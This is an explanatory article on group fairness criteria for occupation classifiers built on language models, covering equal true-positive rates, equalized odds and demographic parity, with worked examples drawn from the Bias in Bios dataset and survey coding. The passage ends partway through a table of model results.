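# Equal true-positive rates and other group fairness criteria for occupation classifiers built on language models

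## Occupation classifiers and the rates used to audit them

An occupation classifier assigns one occupation from a fixed list to a text about a person, such as a company biography, a professional networking profile or a short survey answer. Such classifiers often recognise men and women in the same occupation at different rates. A classifier might correctly label 80 of every 100 male architects but only 70 of every 100 female architects. Group fairness criteria specify which rates should match across groups. An auditor usually tests a classifier against these criteria by running it on texts about people whose occupation and gender are known, then comparing the results for women and men.

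Fairness researchers most often have recruiters in mind as the users of occupation classifiers. Recruiters browse candidates' websites to work out what each person currently does, and *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that machine learning could shorten this task. If the classifier labels a surgeon as a "physician", a recruiter who searches for surgeons may never see that person.

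Statistical offices do the same task on a larger scale. Their surveys ask people to describe their jobs in their own words, and the offices then assign each answer a code from an official classification. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Census Bureau does this for the American Community Survey, which collects over 2 million industry and occupation write-ins a year. Clerks reviewed every write-in until 2012, and about 70% of cases after that. In late 2025 the Bureau switched to a coder built on a large language model, and the share of cases that receive both an industry and an occupation code automatically rose from 28% to 52%. *SOCbot* (2026) codes the job title during the interview and asks follow-up questions when the title is too vague. *Survey Assist*, a British prototype from the Office for National Statistics,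 has no working occupation component yet. Researchers also use coded jobs. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses LinkedIn job titles that a data firm sorted into 150 groups.

The Office for National Statistics notes that its occupation codes are used for population statistics and do not directly affect any individual. A recruiter's search picks out particular people, so a classification mistake can affect individuals.

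Survey coding is also much harder than the task in most fairness studies. Studies of biographies work with about 28 occupations and a paragraph of text. In survey coding, official classifications have hundreds or thousands of categories, and a typical answer is two to four words long, according to Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system, built on a language model, chose the reference code for 42.6% of 36,062 job descriptions. For comparison, human coders agree with each other only 51% to 56% of the time.

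### Three ways to build a classifier on a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. There are three common ways to turn one into an occupation classifier.

The most thorough method is fine-tuning. Developers add an output layer that produces one score per occupation, then adjust the model's weights on examples with known labels. The Census Bureau fine-tuned its coder from Llama, Meta's openly available model, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that take little compute to train while the original weights stay fixed. Two output layers predict industry and occupation together, so that "hospital" as the employer makes a healthcare job more likely. The coder was trained on write-ins that clerks had coded in 2024. It cannot invent a new code because its output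 layers contain only official ones. It gives each code a probability, and clerks handle the cases below a cut-off. Beckhusen and colleagues report that a cut-off of 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6%, the most that the Bureau allows its human coders.

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and train a small classifier on its embeddings, which takes less computation. An embedding is the list of numbers with which the model represents a text internally. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) writes a classification network as f(x) = W · enc(x), where enc turns the text x into an embedding and W is a single layer that turns the embedding into scores. Developers can freeze enc and train only W. For 28 occupations and Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, W has about 115,000 weights, compared with eight billion in the model. This method requires access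 to the model's internals, which providers of closed models such as GPT-4o do not give.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples. The user puts the biography and the list of occupations into a prompt and asks for the person's occupation. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 occupations. An unconstrained model may reply with an occupation that is not on the list, or with a whole sentence, and the auditor then has to guess how to count the reply. Biswas and colleagues avoided this with software that blocks every output except the 25 names, so each biography received exactly one valid label.

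An auditor can also use the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens for each occupation instead of its written answer. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, used this method on several models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, but the list had 28 occupations, so they gave each missing occupation a log probability of −50, which makes its probability effectively zero. Because raw probabilities also shift with the wording of the prompt, Xian and colleagues refitted them on labelled biographies with logistic regression, so the method was no longer strictly zero-shot.

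A list of hundreds of occupation codes makes a prompt unwieldy, so survey coders usually add a search step. In the pipeline Rossow (2025) describes for Zambia's Labour Force Survey, a retrieval system first narrows the possible codes, and the language model picks from those that remain.

These choices affect the rates an audit reports, even for the same model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses an easier test, in which the model chooses between the correct profession and one fixed alternative. Random guessing scores 50% on that test and under 4% with 28 options, so rates from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

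### How Bias in Bios was made

Most of the evidence on gender gaps in occupation classifiers comes from one dataset, Bias in Bios. De-Arteaga and colleagues built it from sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that began with two capitalised words, resembling a name, followed by "is a(n) ... title", where the title was an occupation from the official US classification. They kept the 28 occupations most frequent in a small sample and merged some variants, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. They removed duplicates by matching names and occupations.

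The researchers take each biography's occupation label from its opening sentence, then remove that sentence because it reveals the answer. In their invented example, a biography opens by calling Nancy Lee a registered nurse. The classifier must predict "nurse" from only the text that follows, which describes her degree and her experience with patient support and diabetes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns in the biography. The subject or someone close to them usually writes a professional biography, in the third person, so "she" or "he" probably reflects how the person identifies. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label doesn't fit everyone. They also made a scrubbed version of each biography by deleting the subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs".

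The resulting dataset has 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. The occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 professors, almost 30% of the total, and 1,406 rappers. The researchers put 65% of the biographies into a training set, 10% into a validation set for tuning and 25% into a test set, and kept the mix of occupations the same in each. They made the test set large because some occupations have few members of one gender. Even so, it holds only about 350 rappers, so a rate calculated for rappers of one gender is imprecise.

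Later studies often use slightly different copies. Xian and colleagues sampled from one with 393,423 biographies. Biswas and colleagues dropped interior designers, personal trainers and rappers from another copy, which left 391,895 biographies.

### One occupation against all the others

To compute fairness rates, an auditor takes one occupation at a time and treats the other 27 as a single category. The invented counts below describe a classifier run on 5,000 women and 5,000 men, with "software engineer" as the chosen occupation.

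| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers given the right label (true positives, TP) | 140 | 400 |
| Software engineers given another label (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 100 |
| Other people given the label "software engineer" (false positives, FP) | 48 | 90 |
| Other people given another label (true negatives, TN) | 4,752 | 4,410 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

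| Rate | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group who are software engineers | (TP + FN) / total | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| True-positive rate (TPR): share of software engineers whom the classifier recognises | TP / (TP + FN) | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| False-positive rate (FPR): share of other people who wrongly get the label | FP / (FP + TN) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Precision: share of "software engineer" labels that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 74.5% | 81.6% |
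| Predicted share: share of the group who get the label | (TP + FP) / total | 3.8% | 9.8% |

The TPR gap is women's TPR minus men's, here 70 − 80 = −10 percentage points. A negative gap means the classifier misses women in the occupation more often than it misses men.

Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this. The classifier is correct for 97.8% of the women and 96.2% of the men in the example. Its accuracy for women is high because most of them are not software engineers and are easy to rule out.

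The rates are not independent of one another. Writing p for the base rate:

predicted share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

precision = p × TPR / predicted share

For women, the first line gives 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0376, which the table rounds to 3.8%. So when two groups have different base rates, making one rate equal across them will often force another to differ.

An auditor who can query the classifier and knows each person's gender can compute the predicted share, but computing the TPR, the FPR or precision also requires each person's true occupation. This is partly why Biswas and colleagues chose to audit predicted shares.

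A table with two categories loses some information. When the classifier misses a software engineer, it assigns that person to another occupation, perhaps as a false positive for "professor", but the table does not show which one. A complete audit would use a grid of 28 true occupations by 28 predicted ones for each gender. Xian and colleagues define their measure of equalized odds on that grid, as the largest difference between groups in any cell. On Bias in Bios, they found that the differences in TPR, which lie on the grid's diagonal, dominate that measure.

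### From 28 gaps to one number

Repeating the calculation for every occupation gives 28 TPR gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues define the rate for gender g and occupation y as

TPR(g, y) = P(predicted occupation = y | gender = g, true occupation = y)

and subtract the men's rate from the women's. Some gaps come out positive and others negative; for surgeons, one of their classifiers had a gap of −16.5 points. Studies usually boil the 28 numbers down to one of four summaries:

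- The mean absolute gap drops the minus signs and takes the average.
- The root mean square (RMS) gap squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.
- The largest gap is the one furthest from zero in either direction.
- The correlation with women's share compares each occupation's gap with the percentage of its members who are women.

Suppose that two classifiers each cover 28 occupations. The first has a gap of 1 point in every occupation, and the second has a gap of 28 points in one occupation and none elsewhere. Both have a mean absolute gap of 1 point, but the second has a larger RMS gap (5.3 points, compared with 1) and a larger maximum gap (28 points, compared with 1).

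A correlation near 1 means that the classifier tends to do better on women, relative to men, in occupations where women's share is higher. It does not measure the size of the gaps, since shrinking every gap to a tenth would leave it unchanged. Women's share of an occupation also differs from the base rate. In the invented table, 200 of the 700 software engineers are women, a share of 28.6%, while the base rate among women is 4%.

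Some papers also report a single overall difference in TPR, which can be small even when the gaps for individual occupations are large. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall difference of 6.05 points and an RMS gap of 28.50 for an unmodified Llama 3.1. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the overall figure but not in the RMS, which squares them. However, the RMS gives rappers as much weight as professors, so it is sensitive to noise in small occupations.

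None of these measures determines which differences are unfair, and there are four main views on that. The first is that the classifier should recognise women and men who hold an occupation equally often, which means equal TPRs. The second is that it should assign each occupation to the same share of women as of men, whatever jobs they hold. The third is that a predicted occupation, or a stated probability, should be equally reliable for both. The fourth is that changing only the name or the pronouns in a biography should not change the predicted occupation, which is a requirement on individual texts rather than group rates.

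## The case for equal true-positive rates

A classifier that recognises 71% of male surgeons should also recognise 71% of female surgeons. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made the general argument for this requirement, which they call equal opportunity, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Using bank loans as their main example, they argued that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to. The requirement sets no condition on how the lender treats people who would default.

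In occupation classification, holding the occupation corresponds to repaying a loan, and being labeled correctly corresponds to receiving one. If the classifier mislabels female surgeons at a higher rate than male surgeons, recruiters who search for surgeons miss a larger share of the women, who then hear about fewer jobs.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity for a classifier with two classes. Y is a person's true class, Ŷ is the predicted class, A is the person's group, and class 1 is the desirable outcome:

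P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Each side is one group's TPR. Equalized odds is stricter, because it also covers people whose true class is 0:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 0, each side of the equation is one group's FPR. Equalized odds therefore means equal TPRs and equal FPRs. More generally, it means Ŷ is independent of A given Y, so if you know someone's true class, learning their group doesn't help you guess the prediction.

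Both definitions allow a perfect classifier, because if every prediction is right, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 0% in each group, whatever the base rates. Demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues see compatibility with perfect accuracy as a major advantage of their criteria, since developers can move towards fairness by making the classifier more accurate.

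Equal true-positive rates (TPRs) don't guarantee accuracy. A classifier that labels nobody a surgeon has a TPR of 0% for both women and men, and it satisfies both definitions for that occupation. An audit should therefore report the two TPRs as well as the gap between them.

Hardt and colleagues also argue from incentives. Without a fairness requirement, a lender may not find it worthwhile to work out which members of a small group are creditworthy, and those who are miss out on loans they would have repaid. If TPRs must be equal, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in any other. A lender who can't tell good borrowers from bad ones then has to accept some losses from defaults, but can reduce them by investing in better data, which the applicants could not do for themselves.

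"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt et al., 2016) estimated the cost of fairness criteria to a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Separate cut-offs for each racial group that equalised true-positive rates kept 92.8%. Equalized odds kept only 80.2%, because the lender then had to classify everyone as poorly as the group for which the scores work worst.

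TPRs don't show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary cases. In one, the most accurate score uses a stand-in for the person's group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only a feature that directly affects loan repayment, such as wealth. Only the first looks like profiling, but group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test that uses only those three can distinguish them. They therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. A low TPR for female surgeons might come from the classifier's use of the word "she", or from women's biographies mentioning operations less often.

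### What changes with 28 occupations

The two-class definition of equal opportunity needs one desirable class, and a list of occupations doesn't have one. For a nurse, the desirable label is "nurse". Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, therefore require equal TPRs for every class on the list:

P(Ŷ = y | women, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = y | men, Y = y), for every occupation y

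Equal opportunity equalises only the rates of correct predictions, while equalized odds equalises the error rates too. The grid of true and predicted occupations mentioned earlier is called a confusion matrix, and each row shows how often people in one occupation get each label. *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) extends equalized odds to many classes by requiring the same confusion matrix for every group. For two genders and 28 occupations, equal opportunity requires 28 equalities, one for each cell on the diagonal, while equalized odds requires 28 × 27 = 756, since each row adds up to 100% and its last cell follows from the others.

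These invented figures satisfy equal opportunity for surgeons but violate equalized odds:

| Predicted label | Female surgeons | Male surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 70% | 70% |
| Physician | 10% | 25% |
| Nurse | 20% | 5% |

The classifier misses 30% of the men and 30% of the women. Most of the men it misses still appear in a search for physicians, while most of the women it misses appear in a search for nurses.

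Putzel and Lee say that whether this difference matters depends on the use. When a model predicts how soon someone will reoffend, some mistakes are much worse than others, so they want the rate of each specific error to match across groups. When a college sorts admitted students into regular admission, a scholarship or an honours programme, every outcome is good and equal TPRs may be enough. They also define an intermediate criterion, which requires equal TPRs and also requires that, among misclassified people, each label turns up equally often in each group. A group can then have more of one specific error if it has fewer of another.

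Exact equality is unrealistic on real data, so *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) includes a tolerance, α. Under its version of equal opportunity, the true-positive rates of any two groups may differ by at most α in every occupation. If α is 5 percentage points, a classifier with a gap of −16.5 points in even one occupation fails the criterion.

Auditors can't test many-class equalized odds by comparing women's and men's false-positive rates (FPRs) for one occupation with all the other occupations pooled together. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of physicians and 1% of nurses as surgeons, whatever their gender. Suppose also that 80% of the women who are not surgeons are nurses and 20% are physicians, with the proportions reversed for men. The FPR for "surgeon" is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% for women and 8.2% for men. The classifier treats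 women and men in each occupation identically, but the FPRs differ because women and men hold different jobs.

### TPR gaps in the 2019 study

De-Arteaga and colleagues chose the TPR gap as their measure because it let them study whether classifiers deepen existing gender imbalances. They trained three classifiers on Bias in Bios, none of them built on a large language model:

- The bag-of-words classifier records which words appear in a biography and ignores their order. A logistic regression for each occupation turns this record into a prediction.
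- The word-embedding classifier represents each word as a list of numbers that captures something of its meaning, averages the lists over the biography and uses the same kind of regression.
- The deep recurrent neural network processes the text in both directions and learns how much weight to give each word.

When names and pronouns were left in the texts, the correlation between the TPR gap and women's share of the occupation was 0.85 for bag-of-words, 0.86 for word embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. A linear fit on women's share would therefore account for roughly 67% to 74% of the variation in the gaps. This pattern hurts both genders, because each tended to have the lower TPR in occupations where it was underrepresented.

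Surgeons show what this does to a pool of candidates. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, and the bag-of-words classifier recognises 54.5% of them, compared with 71% of the men. For every 1,000 surgeons, that gives:

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surgeons | 146 | 854 | 14.6% |
| Surgeons the classifier finds | 79.6 | 606.3 | 11.6% |

Women would be even scarcer among the surgeons a recruiter found using this classifier than among all the surgeons in the dataset.

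### Why a lower TPR shrinks a minority

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any occupation where a minority gender has the lower TPR. Let π be women's share of the occupation, and let T_w and T_m be the TPRs for women and men. By Bayes' theorem, women's share of the people whom the classifier correctly finds is

π′ = π × T_w / (π × T_w + (1 − π) × T_m)

Men's share, 1 − π′, has the same denominator, with (1 − π) × T_m on top. Dividing one share by the other gives

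π′ / (1 − π′) = [π / (1 − π)] × [T_w / T_m]

The left side is the ratio of women to men among the people the classifier finds, and π / (1 − π) is the same ratio in the occupation as a whole. If T_w is smaller than T_m, the last factor is below 1, so the ratio falls and π′ is smaller than π, which proves the theorem. For surgeons the factor is 54.5 / 71, or about 0.77, and the ratio drops from 17 women per 100 men to 13.

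The theorem as they state it assumes that women are less than half of the occupation, but the proof doesn't use this. The assumption only determines whether the change makes the imbalance worse. If women are the majority and have a slightly lower TPR, the group found is closer to balance than the occupation is. The formula also provides an argument for equal opportunity, since π′ equals π exactly when the two TPRs are equal. (This assumes that the occupation includes both genders and that the classifier finds some of its members.)

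Losing three percentage points in one search may seem minor, so De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated what happens when the process repeats. In their simulation, the people whom the classifier correctly finds in one round form the entire pool for the next. They used the neural network's results to fit a straight line that predicts the TPR gap from a gender's share of the pool. In each round they read the gap off the line and calculated the next share, for ten rounds. The same gap can come from different TPRs, such as 60% and 80% or 70% and 90%, and these change the pool at different speeds, so the results form a band. The imbalances grew over time. (The paper's printed update formula adds the gap to one gender's TPR to get the other's, while its own definition of the gap requires subtraction.)

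If the TPRs for surgeons stayed at 54.5% for women and 71% for men, women would fall from 14.6% of the pool to 4.4% after five rounds and 1.2% after ten. In the simulation, the gap between these rates also widens as women's share falls.

Both calculations assume that a surgeon missed by one search leaves the pool for good and that nobody new joins. They are not forecasts, because actual surgeons can apply for jobs directly and medical schools keep training more of them.

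### Compounding injustice

This arithmetic becomes an objection only when combined with a moral premise. De-Arteaga and colleagues take theirs from the law professor Deborah Hellman, who argues that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustices. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) draws on a 1969 decision in which a US appeals court prohibited a paper company's seniority system that effectively kept black workers out of better-paid jobs, because the system carried past discrimination into the present.

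In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) sets two conditions for compounding an injustice. The actor must worsen or entrench the harm of an earlier injustice, and must take that injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting. One of her examples is a life insurer that charges a victim of domestic abuse more because she is more likely to die. The insurer didn't cause the abuse, but it adds a financial harm to the physical one, and it does so because of the abuse. Another example is an employer who rejects an applicant for poor skills that resulted from unjustly underfunded schools. Hellman thinks this also counts, although the employer bears less responsibility than the state does.

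Hellman considers the duty a significant reason against an action, but one that other reasons can outweigh. She thinks the insurer should not charge the victim more. An employer might have good enough reasons to prefer a more skilled applicant, and the duty may change the decision only when candidates are nearly equal.

Hellman (2020), in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, argues that courts should ask why sex predicts a trait, and should presumptively prohibit using sex to predict it if past injustice is the likely reason. Her argument applies to an occupation classifier that treats "she" as evidence against "surgeon". De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise argue that a classifier compounds injustice when the existing gender imbalance in an occupation comes from historical discrimination.

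The surgeon has a stronger complaint in one respect than the applicant from the underfunded school. The recruiter gains nothing by missing the surgeon, because she is qualified for the occupation, whereas the applicant lacks the skills. The developer may still have a reason to use the cue if it makes predictions more accurate overall.

Hellman's principle is narrower than equal opportunity in one respect and broader in another. It covers male nurses only if men's small share of nursing results from an injustice to men, while Hardt and colleagues' argument covers them regardless. But Hellman also stresses that even decisions based on accurate data can compound injustice. A perfect classifier would still produce a pool of surgeons that is 14.6% female. If discrimination caused that low share, her principle may give the recruiter a reason to do more than identify female and male surgeons at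 equal rates.

Some philosophers doubt that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that the main problem is the future harm from inequalities that follow race or gender, such as self-confirming stereotypes. On that view, the harm would be just as bad if the pattern had arisen without injustice. An auditor could then skip the history of surgery and ask whether the classifier sustains the imbalance, which is what the simulation addresses. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, thinks that a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off explains Hellman's cases better. Both philosophers disagree with Hellman about what would make a lower TPR for female surgeons wrong, but neither objection defends the lower rate.

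### Can auditors trust the labels?

The TPR compares predictions with recorded occupations, so errors in the records can distort it. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to choose reliable targets. In Bias in Bios, the recorded occupation is the job title in the biography's opening sentence. Suppose female surgeons introduce themselves as physicians more often than male surgeons do. The dataset then records those women as physicians, so a classifier that labels them physicians is scored as correct, and the TPR gap for surgeons excludes them.

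Wrong labels can also damage the classifier itself. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) trained models after changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. The changes had a large effect on the group's TPR in every dataset studied, and they harmed fairness considerably more than leaving members of the group out of the training data did.

The effect of label errors on an audit depends on whose labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises 545 of 1,000 female surgeons, but the dataset mislabels 200 of the 1,000 as physicians. If those 200 are a random selection, the classifier should recognise about 436 of the remaining 800, and the measured TPR is still about 54.5%. If they are instead women with unusual biographies, and the classifier recognises only 60 of them, it recognises 485 of the other 800. The measured TPR is then 60.6%, above the true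 rate of 54.5%.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) has a more general result for decisions that use a cut-off. If the data understate how many members of a disadvantaged group are qualified, and the errors resemble random relabelling, then cut-offs chosen to equalise TPRs on those data also equalise the true TPRs.

Equal opportunity can also help developers recover from bad labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data that wrongly record some qualified members of one group as unqualified. In the simplest case, the ideal classifier accepts every qualified person and nobody else. Measured against the faulty records, its TPR is 100% in both groups, but some of its correct acceptances in the mislabelled group count as false positives. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity but violates equalized odds. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on the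 faulty data with an equal opportunity constraint produces the best classifier for the true labels.

These replies help most when the errors are close to random within a group, but they don't help much if women with certain kinds of careers consistently describe their jobs differently from men.

### What about false positives?

Equal opportunity places no limit on false positives, which is useful when they are only apparent, as in that example, but is also a weakness. In the earlier invented example of software engineers, the classifier finds 70% of the 200 female engineers and 80% of the 500 male ones. The developer lowers the cut-off for women until their TPR is also 80%. If this raises the FPR among the other 4,800 women from 1% to 3%, the classifier now finds 160 female engineers but also labels 144 other women as engineers.

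Equal opportunity holds for software engineers. But only 52.6% of the women labeled as software engineers are engineers, compared with 81.6% of the men, and a recruiter who notices may start to distrust the label for women. Women are 28.6% of the engineers the classifier finds, which matches their share of the occupation, as the theorem implies. They are 38.3% of everyone on the recruiter's list, because the list also includes false positives, which the theorem doesn't cover.

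Hardt and colleagues accept that equal opportunity can make loans easier to get for minority applicants who will default. They reply that this cost falls on the company, which can pay for a better classifier. This argument is fairly convincing when a recruiter has to open and reject 144 extra profiles, but less so when the misclassified women themselves suffer, for example because a teacher labelled as an engineer no longer appears in searches for teachers.

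With 28 occupations, however, that teacher does affect the TPRs. Every false positive for one occupation is also a false negative for another, so the 144 women lower women's TPRs in the occupations they actually hold. Requiring equal TPRs for all 28 occupations therefore limits false positives indirectly. Women and men in each occupation must be misclassified at the same rate, although they can still be misclassified into different occupations.

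Equalized odds would also constrain which wrong labels each gender receives, but it is hard to check. If an auditor splits the few hundred rappers in the Bias in Bios test set by gender and by the 28 possible predicted labels, many of the groups will contain a handful of people at most.

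## The case for equal shares of predicted occupations

Demographic parity is a criterion about predicted shares alone. It requires the classifier to predict an occupation for the same share of women as of men, whatever jobs they hold:

P(Ŷ = y | women) = P(Ŷ = y | men)

The parity gap for an occupation is the percentage of women the classifier assigns to it minus the percentage of men. In the earlier invented example, the classifier labels 3.8% of women and 9.8% of men as software engineers, so the gap is −6.0 percentage points.

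With 28 occupations, the equation has to hold for every y. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, combine the 28 gaps into a total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of their absolute sizes:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(Ŷ = y | women) − P(Ŷ = y | men)|, summed over all occupations y

Suppose a classifier labels 50% of women as professors, 30% as nurses and 20% as surgeons, while the shares for men are 50%, 10% and 40%. The gaps are 0, +20 and −20 points, so the TV distance is 20%. This is also the smallest share of women whose labels would have to change for the two distributions to match; in this example, 20 of every 100 women would have to move from "nurse" to "surgeon". The distance is 0% if women and men get every label equally often, and 100% if no label goes to both. Small occupations barely affect it, unlike the RMS of the TPR gaps.

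### Reasons to want parity

Parity is practical to check because it doesn't require knowing each person's actual occupation. A regulator or a journalist can send biographies to a closed model, record the predicted occupations and compare the shares between groups. Errors in the labels for actual occupations, which can distort a TPR audit, don't affect this comparison.

Parity is also quick to measure. Kher and colleagues designed a method for choosing among several classifiers while they are in use. The method updates its estimate of the parity gap after every prediction, but it can update its estimate of accuracy only once the true label is known.

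The auditor still needs to know each person's gender and to have a representative set of texts. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors who each held a different, deliberately uneven collection of texts. In all six of their test cases, at least 5% of estimates put the gap beyond 55 points and at least 5% had the wrong sign. The largest true gap was 27.2 points. Adding up the auditors' counts before calculating the gap solves this, as long as the auditors are honest.

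The moral argument for parity is that equal opportunity takes the existing distribution of jobs as given, however unequal. Someone who thinks discrimination kept women out of surgery may not want a fairness standard that a classifier can meet by reproducing the effects of that discrimination. Under parity, women would make up the same share of the people labelled "surgeon" as of the whole pool.

The strength of the case for equal shares depends on what the label is for. If a careers website uses predicted occupations to decide who sees adverts for trainee programmers, the label works like an offer, and there is little reason to base it on who has held such jobs in the past. The case is weakest for a statistical office. If its classifier had to predict each occupation at the same rate for women and men, its figures would show no difference between women's and men's jobs, even where the difference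 is large. A recruiter looking for qualified surgeons is closer to the statistical office, because the recruiter needs the label to be correct.

### An audit of healthcare biographies

Biswas and colleagues published parity figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in October 2026. They grouped the occupations in Bias in Bios into sectors, then measured how often the model predicted a given occupation among everyone whose true occupation was in the same sector. They used the true labels only to choose this population. Their healthcare sector has 48,985 women and 45,742 men. Judging by the occupation percentages published with De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset, it consists of chiropractors, dentists, dietitians, nurses, physicians and surgeons.

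The model predicted "nurse" for 30.0% of the women and 2.8% of the men, and "physician" for 42.3% of the women and 57.1% of the men. On their own, these figures look like strong stereotyping. But many more women than men in the dataset are nurses. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, list the number of women and men in each occupation, which makes it possible to calculate the true shares:

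| Occupation and sector | Predicted: women | Predicted: men | Predicted gap | True: women | True: men | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, healthcare | 30.0% | 2.8% | +27.2 | 35.7% | 4.0% | +31.7 |
| Physician, healthcare | 42.3% | 57.1% | −14.8 | 40.5% | 43.6% | −3.1 |
| Teacher, education | 9.8% | 3.5% | +6.3 | 15.5% | 9.0% | +6.5 |

The gaps are women's share minus men's, in percentage points. Eshuijs and colleagues used a slightly smaller copy of the dataset, so the true shares in the audited copy may differ by a point or two.

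Biswas and colleagues count a gap of up to 5 points in either direction as fair. They call the gap for nurses "very unfair", the one for physicians "moderate" and the one for teachers "near-fair". Comparing these gaps with those in the true shares suggests a different order. The model's gap is smaller than the real one for nurses, about the same for teachers and nearly five times as large for physicians, so the physician result most needs explaining. A classifier that made no mistakes would fail the 5-point test for nurses and teachers and pass it for physicians.

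The predicted shares mix two things, which a formula separates. For gender g,

P(Ŷ = y | g) = Σ P(Y = k | g) × P(Ŷ = y | Y = k, g), summed over all true occupations k

The first factor is the share of that gender who hold occupation k. The second is how often the model gives label y to people of that gender in occupation k. Only the second describes the model's behaviour, but a difference between genders in either one creates a parity gap.

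In the counts from Eshuijs and colleagues, 26.0% of the men in healthcare are surgeons, compared with 4.1% of the women. Suppose the model labelled half of all surgeons as physicians, regardless of gender, and made no other mistakes. It would predict "physician" for 42.6% of women and 56.6% of men, almost exactly what Biswas and colleagues found. Yet every TPR gap would be zero. The model must make other mistakes too, because it also predicts too few nurses. It may, for example, label male nurses as physicians more often than female nurses. We can't tell from the predicted shares alone how much of the gap comes from that and how much comes from confusing surgeons with physicians.

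A parity gap also depends on which people are counted, so it means little unless the auditor states whose biographies were included. The true gap for nurses is 31.7 points within healthcare but 8.6 points across all 28 occupations, because most people in the dataset work in other fields. Physicians make up a smaller share of women than of men within healthcare, but a larger share across the whole dataset, at 10.8% of women and 9.0% of men.

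One response is to replace parity with a requirement that predicted shares match the true ones, which means choosing between different sets of true shares. Parity at least avoids that choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people with online biographies differ from the overall workforce. Women are 14.9% of the surgeons in the counts above, but were 20.0% of employed surgeons in the United States in 2023, according to official figures reproduced in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024). They are 90.9% of the nurses in the counts, and were 87.4% of employed nurses.

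### The gap of a perfect classifier

If a classifier labels everyone correctly, its predicted shares are the true shares. Such a classifier would have a gap of 23.1% on Bias in Bios, based on applying the TV formula to the counts from Eshuijs and colleagues. Nurses contribute the most to that gap, at 9.5% of women and 0.8% of men.

A classifier can't remove this gap without making mistakes, because surgeons are 5.3% of the men in the dataset and 1.1% of the women. A classifier that found every male surgeon and satisfied parity would have to label about 9,700 women as surgeons, when only 1,972 are. If it instead labeled fewer men as surgeons, it would miss about 9,000 of the 11,301 male surgeons. Over all 28 occupations, no classifier that satisfies parity can label more than 89.3% of people correctly. It reaches that limit by labeling every man correctly and mislabeling 23.1% of the women,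 who make up 46.3% of the dataset.

Parity also doesn't restrict which women get the label. Hardt and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a lender could satisfy parity by accepting the same percentage of applicants from two groups, but choosing qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other. A classifier could likewise identify male surgeons accurately and assign the label to women at random, which would do almost nothing for female surgeons.

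### Sixteen open models

Kher and colleagues measured the TV gap of 16 openly available language models in October 2026. They used a random sample of 30,000 test-set biographies, 46.1% of them about women. Each model received a biography and the list of 28 occupations in a zero-shot prompt, and could answer only with an occupation from the list. The last two rows are calculated reference points, not models.

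| Model | Accuracy | TV gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.1% | 24.6% |
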